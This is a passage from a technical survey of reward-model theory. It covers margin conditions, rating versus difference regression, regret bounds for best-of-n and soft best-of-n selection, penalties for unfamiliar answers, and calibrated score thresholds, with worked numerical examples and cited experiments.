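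Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, apply a similar condition to selecting the answer with the highest reward-model score from a fixed set. Their condition limits how often the best answer's chance of beating a rival is close to one half. They prove that, under this condition, the regret of the chosen answer is at most a constant times $E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$, where $E$ is the average squared error of the scores. Without the condition, the exponent is $1/3$.

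These powers understate how quickly regret falls as scores become more accurate. If the model picks the wrong answer, the reward lost is at most the sum of the errors in the scores of the best answer and the chosen answer. Averaging this over prompts gives a regret of order $E^{1/2}$ with no margin condition, so the published rate improves on this only when $\alpha$ is above ½. Splitting at $t$ as before gives $E^{1/(2-\alpha)}$, which is better than $E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$ for every $\alpha$ below 1.

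For a deep network trained on $N$ comparisons, Luo and colleagues show that $E$ falls roughly as $N^{-s/(d+2s)}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $s$ measures how smooth the true reward is. With $d=10$ and $s=2$, halving $E$ takes 128 times as many comparisons. Halving the regret takes the same increase as $\alpha$ approaches 1, but about two million times as many comparisons under their bound without a margin condition. Language-model representations normally have thousands of dimensions, which makes the rate too slow for the bound to be useful in practice unless the reward depends on far fewer dimensions.

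One set of experiments used ten-dimensional simulated prompts with two possible answers. Between 10% and 80% of the training preferences were made ambiguous by redrawing their win probabilities from the range 40% to 60%. As the share of ambiguous preferences grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run.

Developers sometimes discard pairs with similar ratings, hoping to keep only clear preferences. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required rating gap from one point to five cut the training set from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The resulting policies' win rates against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length, were all between 36.6% and 39.0%. Training on the smaller set worked about as well, although the filter also changed which models' answers the pairs contained.

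### Which comparisons the data contain

Clear preferences don't help if judges compare the wrong answers. Luo and colleagues assume that judges compare the answers on the menu often enough to link them all firmly. Pukdee and colleagues define a more general measure, connectivity, for any class of models. Connectivity is high when two models that score the test answers differently must also assign different gaps to the training pairs, so that the training loss can reveal the error.

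Their accuracy bound uses the fact that a pair stays in the right order as long as the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. Low connectivity makes the errors larger, and when the true gap is small, even a small error can reverse the order.

They tested this with linear reward models trained on Llama-3.1-8B's internal representations. Each model was trained on 10,000 pairs from one data set and tested on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a stronger reward model had relabelled. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2% accuracy. SHP, a data set built from Reddit, gave 78.4%, and two safety-focused data sets gave 74.8% and 74.0%. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test pairs but the smallest score gaps, while the safety data had large gaps and low connectivity. With only four data sets, this pattern is plausible but not firmly established.

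### Ratings or rating differences

When developers have a numerical rating for every answer, they can fit either the ratings or the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines when fitting the differences is better. The data consist of $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ rated answers each, or $N = N_xN_a$ ratings in total. Rating regression minimises the squared error of each score. Difference regression minimises the squared error of the score gap for each pair of answers to the same prompt.

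They assume that the expected rating has the form

$$r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x),$$

where the model class contains $f$ but perhaps not $b$. The term $b(x)$ is a nuisance that depends only on the prompt, like a prompt offset, except that here it is in the data. Raters might, for example, give low marks to every answer to a hard question.

A small example shows how the nuisance can mislead rating regression. Answers A and B get ratings of 9 and 8 on an easy prompt, and 3 and 2 on a hard one. The class contains two models:

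| | Easy prompt: A, B | Hard prompt: A, B | Squared error of ratings | Squared error of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 9, 8 | 3, 2 | | |
| Model 1 | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 8, 9 | 2, 3 | 1 | 4 |

Rating regression selects model 2, which is right about the prompts but wrong about every pair of answers, whereas difference regression selects model 1. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing a case in which the regret of rating regression stays constant as the number of prompts grows, while the probability that difference regression finds the best answers approaches one.

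For a finite class of models, their bounds on the squared error, after subtracting each prompt's average, are roughly

$$\text{ratings: } 2\varepsilon + \frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{differences: } \frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{FR + \sigma^2}{N},$$

leaving out constants and a factor for the size of the class. $F$ is the largest score in the class, $R$ the largest rating, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the ratings, and $\varepsilon$ the error of the best model in the class, which may come entirely from the nuisance. No amount of data reduces $\varepsilon$. Extra answers per prompt average out noise but reveal nothing about new prompts, so the $F^2/N_x$ term shrinks only with more prompts. With $F=1$, $R=10$, 1,000 prompts and eight answers each, the $FR$ term is 0.01 for ratings and 0.00125 for differences.

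For linear models, either difference regression or rating regression can do better. Suppose citing a source makes an answer much better, but some prompts almost always elicit citations and others almost never do. Two answers to the same prompt then rarely differ in whether they cite a source, so difference regression has little data on the effect of citations. Rating regression can also compare ratings across prompts. Taking differences removes the bias from the nuisance, but it discards information and can increase the variance of the estimate.

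Lee and colleagues simulated this with 200 prompts and eight answers each. Every prompt favoured one of two kinds of answer, and the true reward depended on the kind. The table shows the regret of rating regression minus that of difference regression, so a positive number means difference regression had lower regret. The nuisance is measured relative to the typical size of the true reward.

| Share of answers of the rarer kind | No nuisance | Nuisance 0.25 | Nuisance 0.5 | Nuisance 1 | Nuisance 2 |
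|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.059 | +0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

If the rarer kind of answer never appears, differences carry no information about it and difference regression fails badly. When at least 2% of answers are of that kind, difference regression loses at most 0.004, while rating regression can lose 0.249. A developer who doesn't know the size of the nuisance can train on a weighted mix of the two losses and choose the weight that gives the lowest difference loss on held-out prompts. The mix came close to the better method in every row except the first.

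They also ran a best-of-n test on real text. Llama-3.2-3B generated 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models rated them. Linear scorers were trained on 800 of the prompts, with 2 to 512 rated answers per prompt, and then picked one of the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200 prompts. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, difference regression had lower regret under all three reward models. At 512 answers, its regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage.

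The last experiment used the scorers to guide a search through the steps of competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 of 100 problems after training on preferences between steps and 15 after rating regression. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. Each search was run only once, so these differences could easily be chance.

Apart from that search, these results all concern squared losses on numerical ratings. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss under the Bradley-Terry model. Ordinary preference data also tend to contain only a few answers per prompt, far fewer than the 64 at which differences became reliably better in the text experiment.

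## Best-of-n selection and the cost of pairwise errors

Best-of-n returns only the top-scoring answer, so how much a pairwise error matters depends on where in the ranking it occurs. Two made-up reward models for the same prompt illustrate this.

The top-error model gives its highest scores to the worst 0.5% of the reference policy's answers and orders the rest correctly. It misorders a pair when exactly one of the two answers belongs to that 0.5%, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.005 \times 0.995 \approx 0.01$. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 99%.

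The bottom-error model ranks the better half of answers correctly and places them all above the worse half, but it scores the worse half at random. A quarter of all pairs have both answers in the worse half, and the model gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is only 87.5%.

Under best-of-n, the top-error model returns one of the worst answers whenever the samples contain one. This happens with probability $1 - 0.995^n$, which is 8% at $n=16$, 27% at $n=64$ and 72% at $n=256$. The bottom-error model can choose wrongly only if every sample falls in the worse half. At $n=16$, all the samples fall there with probability $(1/2)^{16}$, or about 1 in 65,000.

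The win rates in this table are the probability that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the reference policy.

| $n$ | Top-error model: chance of a worst answer | Top-error model: win rate | Bottom-error model: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 79% | 79% |
| 16 | 8% | 87% | 94% |
| 64 | 27% | 72% | 98% |
| 256 | 72% | 28% | 99.6% |

The 99% accurate model performs best at about $n=14$, and by $n=256$ its choice is considerably worse than a random sample. This overoptimisation occurs without any training of the policy.

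### Errors can grow n-fold

Best-of-n can return an answer $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ samples is $y$, and the probability of that is at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Writing $\pi_n$ for the best-of-n policy,

$$\pi_n(y) \le n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

If the reference policy gives some kind of answer with probability $q$, best-of-n therefore returns that kind with probability at most $nq$. Likewise, if the pairwise error is $\varepsilon$ on two independent answers from the reference policy, it is at most $n\varepsilon$ when best-of-n supplies one of the two instead.

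For the top-error model at $n=16$, this gives a ceiling of 16%, and the actual figure is 8%. For the bottom-error model, the ceiling is above 100% and the actual figure is close to zero. The $n$-fold growth is a worst case that occurs only when the errors are among the highest scores.

### Missing the best sample

Selection regret arises only if best-of-n misses the best of the $n$ samples. The reward model must then have misordered that sample and the one it picked. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of samples, so (leaving ties aside)

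$$P(\text{miss the best sample}) \le \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

The probability of missing the best of $n$ samples is at most $n(n-1)/2$ times the pairwise error rate. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the expected selection regret is at most $R_{\max}$ times this bound. At $n=16$ the factor $n(n-1)/2$ is 120, so the bound guarantees finding the best sample nine times in ten only if pairwise accuracy is at least 99.92%.

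The quadratic growth can occur. Suppose a reward model shuffles the top 1% of answers and ranks all other pairs correctly. Its pairwise error is $0.01^2/2$, or 0.005%. With $n=200$, the samples contain two answers from the shuffled group on average, and the model fails to pick the best sample 37% of the time.

But whenever it does, it still returns a top-1% answer, so the win rate hardly changes. As with near-identical answers, the damage depends on how much the true rewards differ within that top 1%. Theorists studying best-of-n disagree largely over whether those differences should count.

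### A bound on lost wins

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate against the reference policy. They ask how far best-of-n can fall short of some better policy $\pi^\star$ when the pairwise error is $\varepsilon$.

The answer has to depend on coverage, which is how far the answers of $\pi^\star$ are already likely under the reference policy. No amount of selection helps if good answers never turn up among the samples. Sriraman and Block measure the shortfall in coverage by the excess mass

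$$E_M = \sum_y \max\{\pi^\star(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),\, 0\}.$$

Suppose $\pi^\star$ gives an answer 20% of the time and the reference policy gives it 0.1% of the time. A policy that can raise the reference policy's probabilities at most 50-fold can give that answer at most 5% of the time, so the remaining 15 percentage points count towards $E_{50}$. Good coverage means that $E_M$ is small at a modest $M$.

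The proof goes through an imaginary policy $\pi_M$, the closest one to $\pi^\star$ that raises no answer's probability more than $M$-fold.

1. Swap $\pi^\star$ for $\pi_M$, and measure its win rate by the reward model instead of the true reward. The swap costs at most $E_M$. The change of yardstick costs at most $M\varepsilon$, by the argument above with $M$ in place of $n$.
2. Compare $\pi_M$ with best-of-n, using the reward model for both. Rejection sampling can imitate $\pi_M$ by going through the $n$ samples and accepting each with a probability proportional to $\pi_M(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. It accepts a given sample with probability $1/M$ overall, so it rarely rejects them all, and the imitation costs at most $\tfrac12 e^{-n/M}$. Best-of-n picks the highest score from the same samples, so by the reward model's own scores it can't do worse than this imitation.
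3. Go back to the true reward for best-of-n. This costs at most $n\varepsilon$.

Adding these up, for any $M$,

$$\text{win-rate regret} \;\le\; E_M + (M+n)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12 e^{-n/M}.$$

The published theorem sets $M = n/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and drops the constants, which leaves an error term of order $n\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the excess mass at that $M$.

Let $\pi^\star$ draw at random from the truly best tenth of the reference policy's answers. Its win rate is 95%, and $E_{10}=0$. With a pairwise error of 1%, the bound on the loss is lowest at $n=16$, where it is 36 percentage points. The top-error model actually loses 8 points there. With a pairwise error of 0.01%, the bound is lowest at about $n=62$, where it is below one point. So the bound is loose at the accuracies reward models usually reach, but it has the right shape, with one term that falls as $n$ grows and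 another that rises.

### No method does much better in the worst case

Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every method that works only from samples and their scores. For any such method there is a case with pairwise error at most $\varepsilon$ in which the win-rate regret is at least a constant times

$$\min_{M\ge1}\,\{M\varepsilon + E_M\}.$$

In this construction, the reward model gives every answer the same score, while the true reward is high only on a small set $A$ that has probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy. The scores give no information about $A$, so we can choose $A$ such that the method returns an answer in it with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. Suppose $\pi^\star$ is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to return an answer in $A$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, $\pi^\star$ returns an answer in $A$ 20% of the time and the method does so at most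 2% of the time, so the gap in win rate is at least nine percentage points.

The upper bound matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is close to optimal for win rate in the worst case. In that case, the reward model is useless on exactly the answers that matter, so another method could still do better with real reward models. The right $n$ also depends on $\varepsilon$ and on coverage, which the developer seldom knows for a single prompt.

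Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-n needs enough samples. If 1% of the reference policy's answers are good, 100 samples contain no good answer 37% of the time.

The result extends to win rates against another opponent, such as a stronger chatbot, but the error term is multiplied by $L$, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability to the reference policy's probability for any answer. For long texts from a much stronger opponent, $L$ could be large enough to make the guarantee vacuous.

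### Drawing from the top 1/M

In plain best-of-n, the number of samples also determines how strongly the method relies on the reward model. Sriraman and Block separate the two by adding a parameter $M$. The developer takes $n$ samples, keeps the $n/M$ (rounded up) with the highest scores, and returns one of those at random.

With $n=M$ this is ordinary best-of-n. As $n$ grows with $M$ fixed, the method approaches a random draw from the top $1/M$ of all the reference policy's answers, and that policy never raises a probability more than $M$-fold. Up to constants, the regret bound becomes

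$$E_M + M\varepsilon + \frac1n,$$

in which nothing rises with $n$.

Suppose the top-error model ranks 256 samples and we return one at random from its top 16. The samples contain 1.28 of the worst answers on average, and the model ranks them all at the top, so this method returns one about 8% of the time. Its win rate is 89%, compared with 28% for best-of-256 and 87% for best-of-16.

But the method doesn't take full advantage of a good reward model. If the scores were perfect, drawing from the top 16 of 256 would win 97% of the time, while best-of-256 would win 99.6%. The developer also has to choose $M$. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice wherever people don't need a guarantee against decline.

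### Measured by expected reward, best-of-n falls short

A year earlier, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had reached a less favourable verdict (Block is an author of both papers). They assume a small mean squared error between the reward model and the true reward on the reference policy's answers, and they measure regret in expected true reward. Let $s$ be the square root of that mean squared error. Their coverage measure is the average ratio

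$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

In the worst case, no method can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14 s\sqrt{C}$. For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R_{\max}\,C}{n} + s\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term is there because $\pi^\star$ can spend at most $C/n$ of its probability on answers that it favours more than $n$-fold, which best-of-n may fail to reach. The other follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With $w = \pi_n/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the average error on returned answers is

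$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w\,|\hat r - r|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}\; s \le s\sqrt{n},$$

because $w$ is at most $n$ and averages 1.

Choosing the $n$ that balances the two terms gives a regret of order $s^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't achieve a better exponent. When $s = 0.01$, $s^{2/3}$ is about 0.046, while the best possible order, $s$, is 0.01.

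The trouble is again that $n$ does two jobs. A good policy may favour most of its answers only slightly and a few of them a hundredfold. To reach those few, best-of-n needs $n$ of about 100, and it then puts nearly all its probability on the top few per cent of scores. Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, spreads its bets instead. It aims for the policy

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

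where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exact solution when a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average squared probability ratio, replaces the KL penalty. An answer's weight rises in a straight line with its score, so a few very high scores can't take over. In practice the algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from the samples and then uses rejection sampling. With a suitable $\beta$ its regret is of order $s\sqrt{C}$, the best possible, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as $n$ grows.

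They tested it with 8,192 samples per prompt. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

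The algorithm helps with the weakest reward model and makes no clear difference with the better ones. The comparison also favors the algorithm, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but fixed $n$ at a very large value. Sriraman and Block point out that a tuned best-of-n mostly did better.

### Why the two results are compatible

The papers assume different things about the reward model. If a model ranks every answer correctly, doubling its scores leaves the pairwise error at zero but can make the squared error arbitrarily large. Conversely, if half of all answers have nearly equal true rewards, a tiny amount of noise scrambles their order, so the pairwise error is substantial even though the squared error is negligible.

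Win rate and expected reward also measure different losses. Missing an answer loses at most one win, however valuable the answer was, but it loses the answer's full value in expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error can't limit the loss in expected reward. In their construction, the reward model gives the same top score to every answer in a set that has probability $1/M$. A fraction of the set is worthless, and the rest is worth some amount $c$. No method can tell the two apart from the scores, so every method loses a fixed fraction of $c$. Multiplying $c$ by a thousand multiplies the regret by a thousand without changing any pairwise comparison.

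This proof works only if true rewards have no upper limit. If they can't exceed $R_{\max}$, the earlier bound on selection regret applies, and small pairwise error does limit the expected loss, but with a factor of order $n^2$ instead of $n$.

When every answer is simply right or wrong, the difference disappears. Let $p$ be the share of right answers under the reference policy. Counting ties as half a win, a policy that is right with probability $a$ has a win rate of

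$$a(1-p) + \tfrac12\big[ap + (1-a)(1-p)\big] = \tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12 a.$$

Regret in win rate is therefore exactly half of regret in expected reward. Coverage is simpler too, because the policy that draws from the right answers raises the probability of each by the same factor, $1/p$, so no rare answer needs a larger $n$ than the others. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n reaches the optimal order, up to a logarithm, when the largest ratio is no bigger than the average one. They suggest this is why their algorithm gained so little on mathematics problems, where a program checks only the final answer.

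The pairwise error in Sriraman and Block's bound counts half a mistake whenever the true reward ties two answers and the learned reward doesn't, or the reverse. If half the answers are right, half of all pairs tie under the true reward. A reward model with continuous scores breaks all of those ties, so its pairwise error is 25% even if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. To apply the bound here, the developer would have to round the scores to two levels first or use a measure that ignores tied pairs.

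### Soft best-of-n

Another way to rely less on the single highest score is to choose among the samples at random, with weights that favour high scores. Soft best-of-n returns sample $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\hat r(y_j)/\beta}}.$$

A very small $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large $\beta$ gives a random sample. The symbol is the same as in reinforcement learning because, as $n$ grows with $\beta$ fixed, the method approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) treats both ordinary and soft best-of-n as low-compute approximations to that policy.

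Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret of soft best-of-n. They first replace each reward by its percentile among the reference policy's answers, which in effect turns expected reward into win rate. Let $1/C$ be the probability that the reference policy gives a truly best answer, and $1/\hat C$ the probability that it gives a top-scoring one. In the notation above, the regret is at most

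$$\sqrt{e_\beta}\,\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C}\big) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\tfrac{\hat C-1}{n}\Big)} + \beta\log C.$$

The error $e_\beta$ is close to the mean squared error when $\beta$ is large, and rises to the largest squared error on any answer as $\beta$ goes to zero. Smoothing thus lowers the first term but adds the last. Smoothing can help overall if the reward model is badly wrong on a few answers, but only does harm if the reward model is perfect.

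This compares two upper bounds, though, and both are weak. If the largest error is 0.1, and the reference policy gives a best answer 1% of the time and a top-scoring answer 1% of the time, the first term of the best-of-n bound is $0.1 \times (10+10) = 2$, while the regret can't exceed 1.

The top-error model gives a better idea of what to expect. On percentile scores, soft best-of-n with many samples behaves almost exactly like plain best-of-n with $n = 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1/14$ its win rate is 87%, the same as best-of-14. So smoothing protects against a badly chosen $n$ but improves little on a well-chosen one.

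The experiments mostly fit this. Aminian and colleagues sampled answers from a language model with one billion parameters to prompts designed to elicit harmful content, and used another language model to judge harmlessness. Under a strong reward model, the scores of ordinary best-of-n did not decline as $n$ grew. Under a weak one, they declined at large $n$ and smoothing reduced the decline, but the differences were small, since every normalised score in that test lay between about 0.48 and 0.52.

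*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) ran a simulation in which the scores were wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. A tuned soft rule earned 10% more true reward than best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that no single $\beta$ was best for both safety and task success under every type of error. It calls soft selection a modest mitigation.

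### Penalising unfamiliar answers

All the methods so far use only the samples' scores and, at most, their probabilities. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also look inside the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the prediction for a new answer is poor, the answer is probably unlike those on which the scores are reliable. Their method, called caution, selects the sample with the highest

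$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the internal representation, $P$ the prediction, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, the reward model that did worst in Huang and colleagues' test. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K answers. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any $n$, then the accuracy at $n=512$.

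| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model removes most of the decline and beats the best result of plain best-of-n. On the other two sets, the penalty works better without the reward model, which means that the model's scores hurt selection there and the method succeeded by overriding them.

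Some of the gain probably comes from formatting. The prompts specified a fixed format for the final answer, which familiar-looking answers tend to follow. In the paper's main example, the reward model gave a high score to a long response that was wrong and ignored the format.

The best accuracy at $n=512$ fell from 81.0% to 74.9% when Yu and colleagues had the predictor imitate a random network instead of the reward model's representation. A larger predictor matched the representation more closely but selected worse answers, apparently because it also predicted unfamiliar ones well. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-n only in a simplified setting with linear rewards and strong conditions. However, Sriraman and Block's lower bound does not cover methods that use the reward model's internals, so their theory does not rule out a real improvement.

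### Losses that concentrate on the top

A developer could instead change the training loss to penalize mistakes at the top of the ranking more heavily. One example is the Infinite Push, which *Sparse Support Vector Infinite Push* (2012) attributes to Rudin. For items labelled good or bad, it counts how many good items each bad item outranks and takes the largest count, whereas the ordinary pairwise loss averages the counts.

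Suppose there are 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. One reward model ranks a single bad answer above all the good ones, and another ranks a single good answer below all the bad ones. Each misorders 100 of the 10,000 good-bad pairs, so both have a pairwise error of 1%. The Infinite Push loss is 100 for the first model and 1 for the second, which reflects their best-of-n performance much more closely. But this loss is sensitive to noise, because one excellent answer mislabelled as bad can determine its whole value.

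Consistency results exist for several targets of this kind. *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (2019) considers classification where a prediction is correct if the true label is among the $k$ highest-scoring labels. It proves that any non-negative surrogate is consistent for this target if it meets a corresponding calibration condition. Duchi and colleagues study search-engine measures that give most weight to the first few results. A surrogate is consistent with these measures exactly when its minimiser puts the results in the right order, so the extra weight on the top results doesn't require a different minimiser. Both results allow any scoring function. The top-$k$ theorem also assumes a fixed list of labels, whereas a reward model scores new answers for every prompt.

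An easier approach under the Bradley-Terry model is to give extra weight to pairs that involve high-scoring answers. The true reward minimises the logistic loss on every pair, so if the reward model can represent the true reward, the weights don't change what perfect training would learn. They affect only where a limited model, or one trained on limited data, makes its remaining errors. This holds only if the weights don't depend on which answer won. Doubling the weight of a comparison whenever the longer answer wins, for example, would add $\log 2$ to the longer answer's fitted lead.

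Reweighting can't help with answers that are missing from the data. Among 1,000 random pairs, only about ten would include one of the top-error model's overrated answers. Finding more of them requires asking judges about the answers that best-of-n returns.

The little experimental evidence available suggests that the form of the loss matters less than the data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) learned weights for preference pairs so that the resulting reward model would rank a set of language models correctly. Bradley-Terry training with these weights did better than both unweighted training and training directly on a smooth version of rank correlation. The goal was to rank language models, though, not answers to one prompt.

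*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests a setting closer to best-of-n. It trained the same small ranker with pairwise, listwise and squared losses on nine data sets, then used it to pick the best of 64 texts. No loss was consistently best. On any one data set, the best and worst losses differed by at most 0.012 in ROUGE-L, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with a reference text.

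## Accepting or rejecting answers by a score threshold

Best-of-n always returns an answer, even when every sample is bad. A developer who would sometimes rather return nothing needs a cut-off score. Developers can also use a cut-off to filter training data, screen a chatbot's answers, stop sampling once an answer is good enough, or pass a question to a person when no answer is. The same cut-off has to work for many prompts, but pairwise training gives no reason to expect that it will.

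Suppose an answer is acceptable if its true reward is above 0. One prompt has two acceptable answers, A and B, and another has two unacceptable ones, C and D. A reward model has learned the exact difference in reward between A and B and between C and D, but it adds −2 to the scores of A and B and +2 to the scores of C and D.

| Answer | True reward | Learned score | Decision with a cut-off at 0 |
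|---|---|---|---|
| A (first prompt) | 3 | 1 | Accept (right) |
| B (first prompt) | 1 | −1 | Reject (wrong) |
| C (second prompt) | −1 | 1 | Accept (wrong) |
| D (second prompt) | −3 | −1 | Reject (right) |

The better answer to each prompt still scores 2 higher than the other, so the model still correctly predicts that the better answer wins 88% of comparisons. But half the decisions to accept or reject are wrong, and moving the cut-off doesn't help. Any cut-off treats A like C and B like D, so it gets one answer in each of those pairs wrong.

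With offsets of −4 and +4 instead, A and B would score −1 and −3, C and D would score 3 and 1, and a cut-off at 0 would get every decision wrong. The pairwise surrogate regret is zero in both cases, so it doesn't limit a threshold's errors.

### Order, comparability and calibration

Three properties of a score are easy to confuse here:

- **Correct order within a prompt** is enough for best-of-n.
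- **Comparable scores across prompts** mean that acceptable answers score above unacceptable ones whichever prompts they belong to. A good cut-off then exists, but the developer needs some labelled answers to find it.
- **Probability calibration** means that of the answers to which the model gives an 80% chance of being acceptable, 80% are. The developer can then work out the cut-off from the costs of each mistake.

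Calibration doesn't imply the other two. In the example, half the answers with a score of 1 are acceptable, and so are half of those with a score of −1. Converting the scores to calibrated probabilities would give every answer 0.5, so any threshold would accept all the answers or none.

If accepting a good answer gains $g$ points, accepting a bad one loses $l$ and rejecting scores zero, accepting has a positive expected score when the probability that the answer is good is above $l/(g+l)$. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in vision-language models, uses two such scoring schemes. One gives 3 points for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so the cut-off is 25%. The other gives 1 and deducts 4, so the cut-off is 80%.

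### What an error in the probability costs

Let $p$ be the true probability that an answer is acceptable and $q$ the model's estimate of it. Scale the losses so that a false acceptance has loss $t$ and a false rejection has loss $1-t$. The expected loss is then $t(1-p)$ for accepting and $(1-t)p$ for rejecting. The first minus the second is $t-p$, so it is best to accept when $p \ge t$ and reject otherwise. The wrong decision adds $|p-t|$ to the expected loss.

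A developer who accepts when $q \ge t$ decides wrongly only if $t$ lies between $p$ and $q$. The extra cost is then at most $|p-q|$. Averaging over answers and applying Pinsker's inequality, as for pairs, gives

$$\text{threshold regret} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|p-q| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12 \times \text{surrogate regret}},$$

where the surrogate regret is now the excess logistic loss in predicting whether single answers are acceptable. A regret of 0.02 nats allows a threshold regret of up to 0.10.

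Pairwise training estimates the probability that A beats B, not the $q$ this bound requires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration layer that converts Bradley-Terry scores into probabilities for uses such as safety gating. This layer is necessary but may not be sufficient, because it can't undo the offsets in the example if its only input is the score.

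*VOILA* (Bhope, Jayaram and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration error to bound the regret of a related decision, how detailed an image to fetch before answering a question about it. For reward models, it matters how that error is measured, because the usual estimate groups answers by predicted probability and errors can cancel within a group. If every answer in the example gets a probability of 0.5, the calibration error is zero, even though $|p-q|$ is 0.5 for every answer.

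### What calibration tests measure

Many calibration results for reward models concern pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) both use expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. They apply it to the probability that one answer beats another or that several answers fall in a certain order. The faulty model in the example would pass such a test perfectly. Pairwise confidence is useful for filtering comparisons. When *WildReward* (2026) ignored pairs with a score gap below 0.2, its accuracy rose to 87% on the half that remained.

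*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closer to measuring acceptability. It sorts scores into bad, normal and good, and compares these categories with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The calibration error was 26.7% for an untuned 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6% for a reward model that predicts probabilities of ordered ratings, and 5.2% for a version of it trained with an additional method. Their accuracies were 70%, 81% and 91%, respectively.

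For step-by-step solutions, a developer can get absolute labels without human judges by completing each partial solution many times and counting the successes. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares predictions with these success rates. One of its measures counts only overestimates, which suits a threshold where false acceptance is worse than false rejection.

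The rainbow-colour question in RewardBench 2 belongs to its Ties test, in which Malik and colleagues compare score gaps instead of probabilities. The result on the test's 102 prompts combines two checks. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must exceed the gap between the highest and lowest right ones. If "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.8, the model passes the first check but fails the second, because the gap between the two right answers, "red" and "green", is 1.0, and the gap between "green" and the wrong answer, "brown", is only 0.2.

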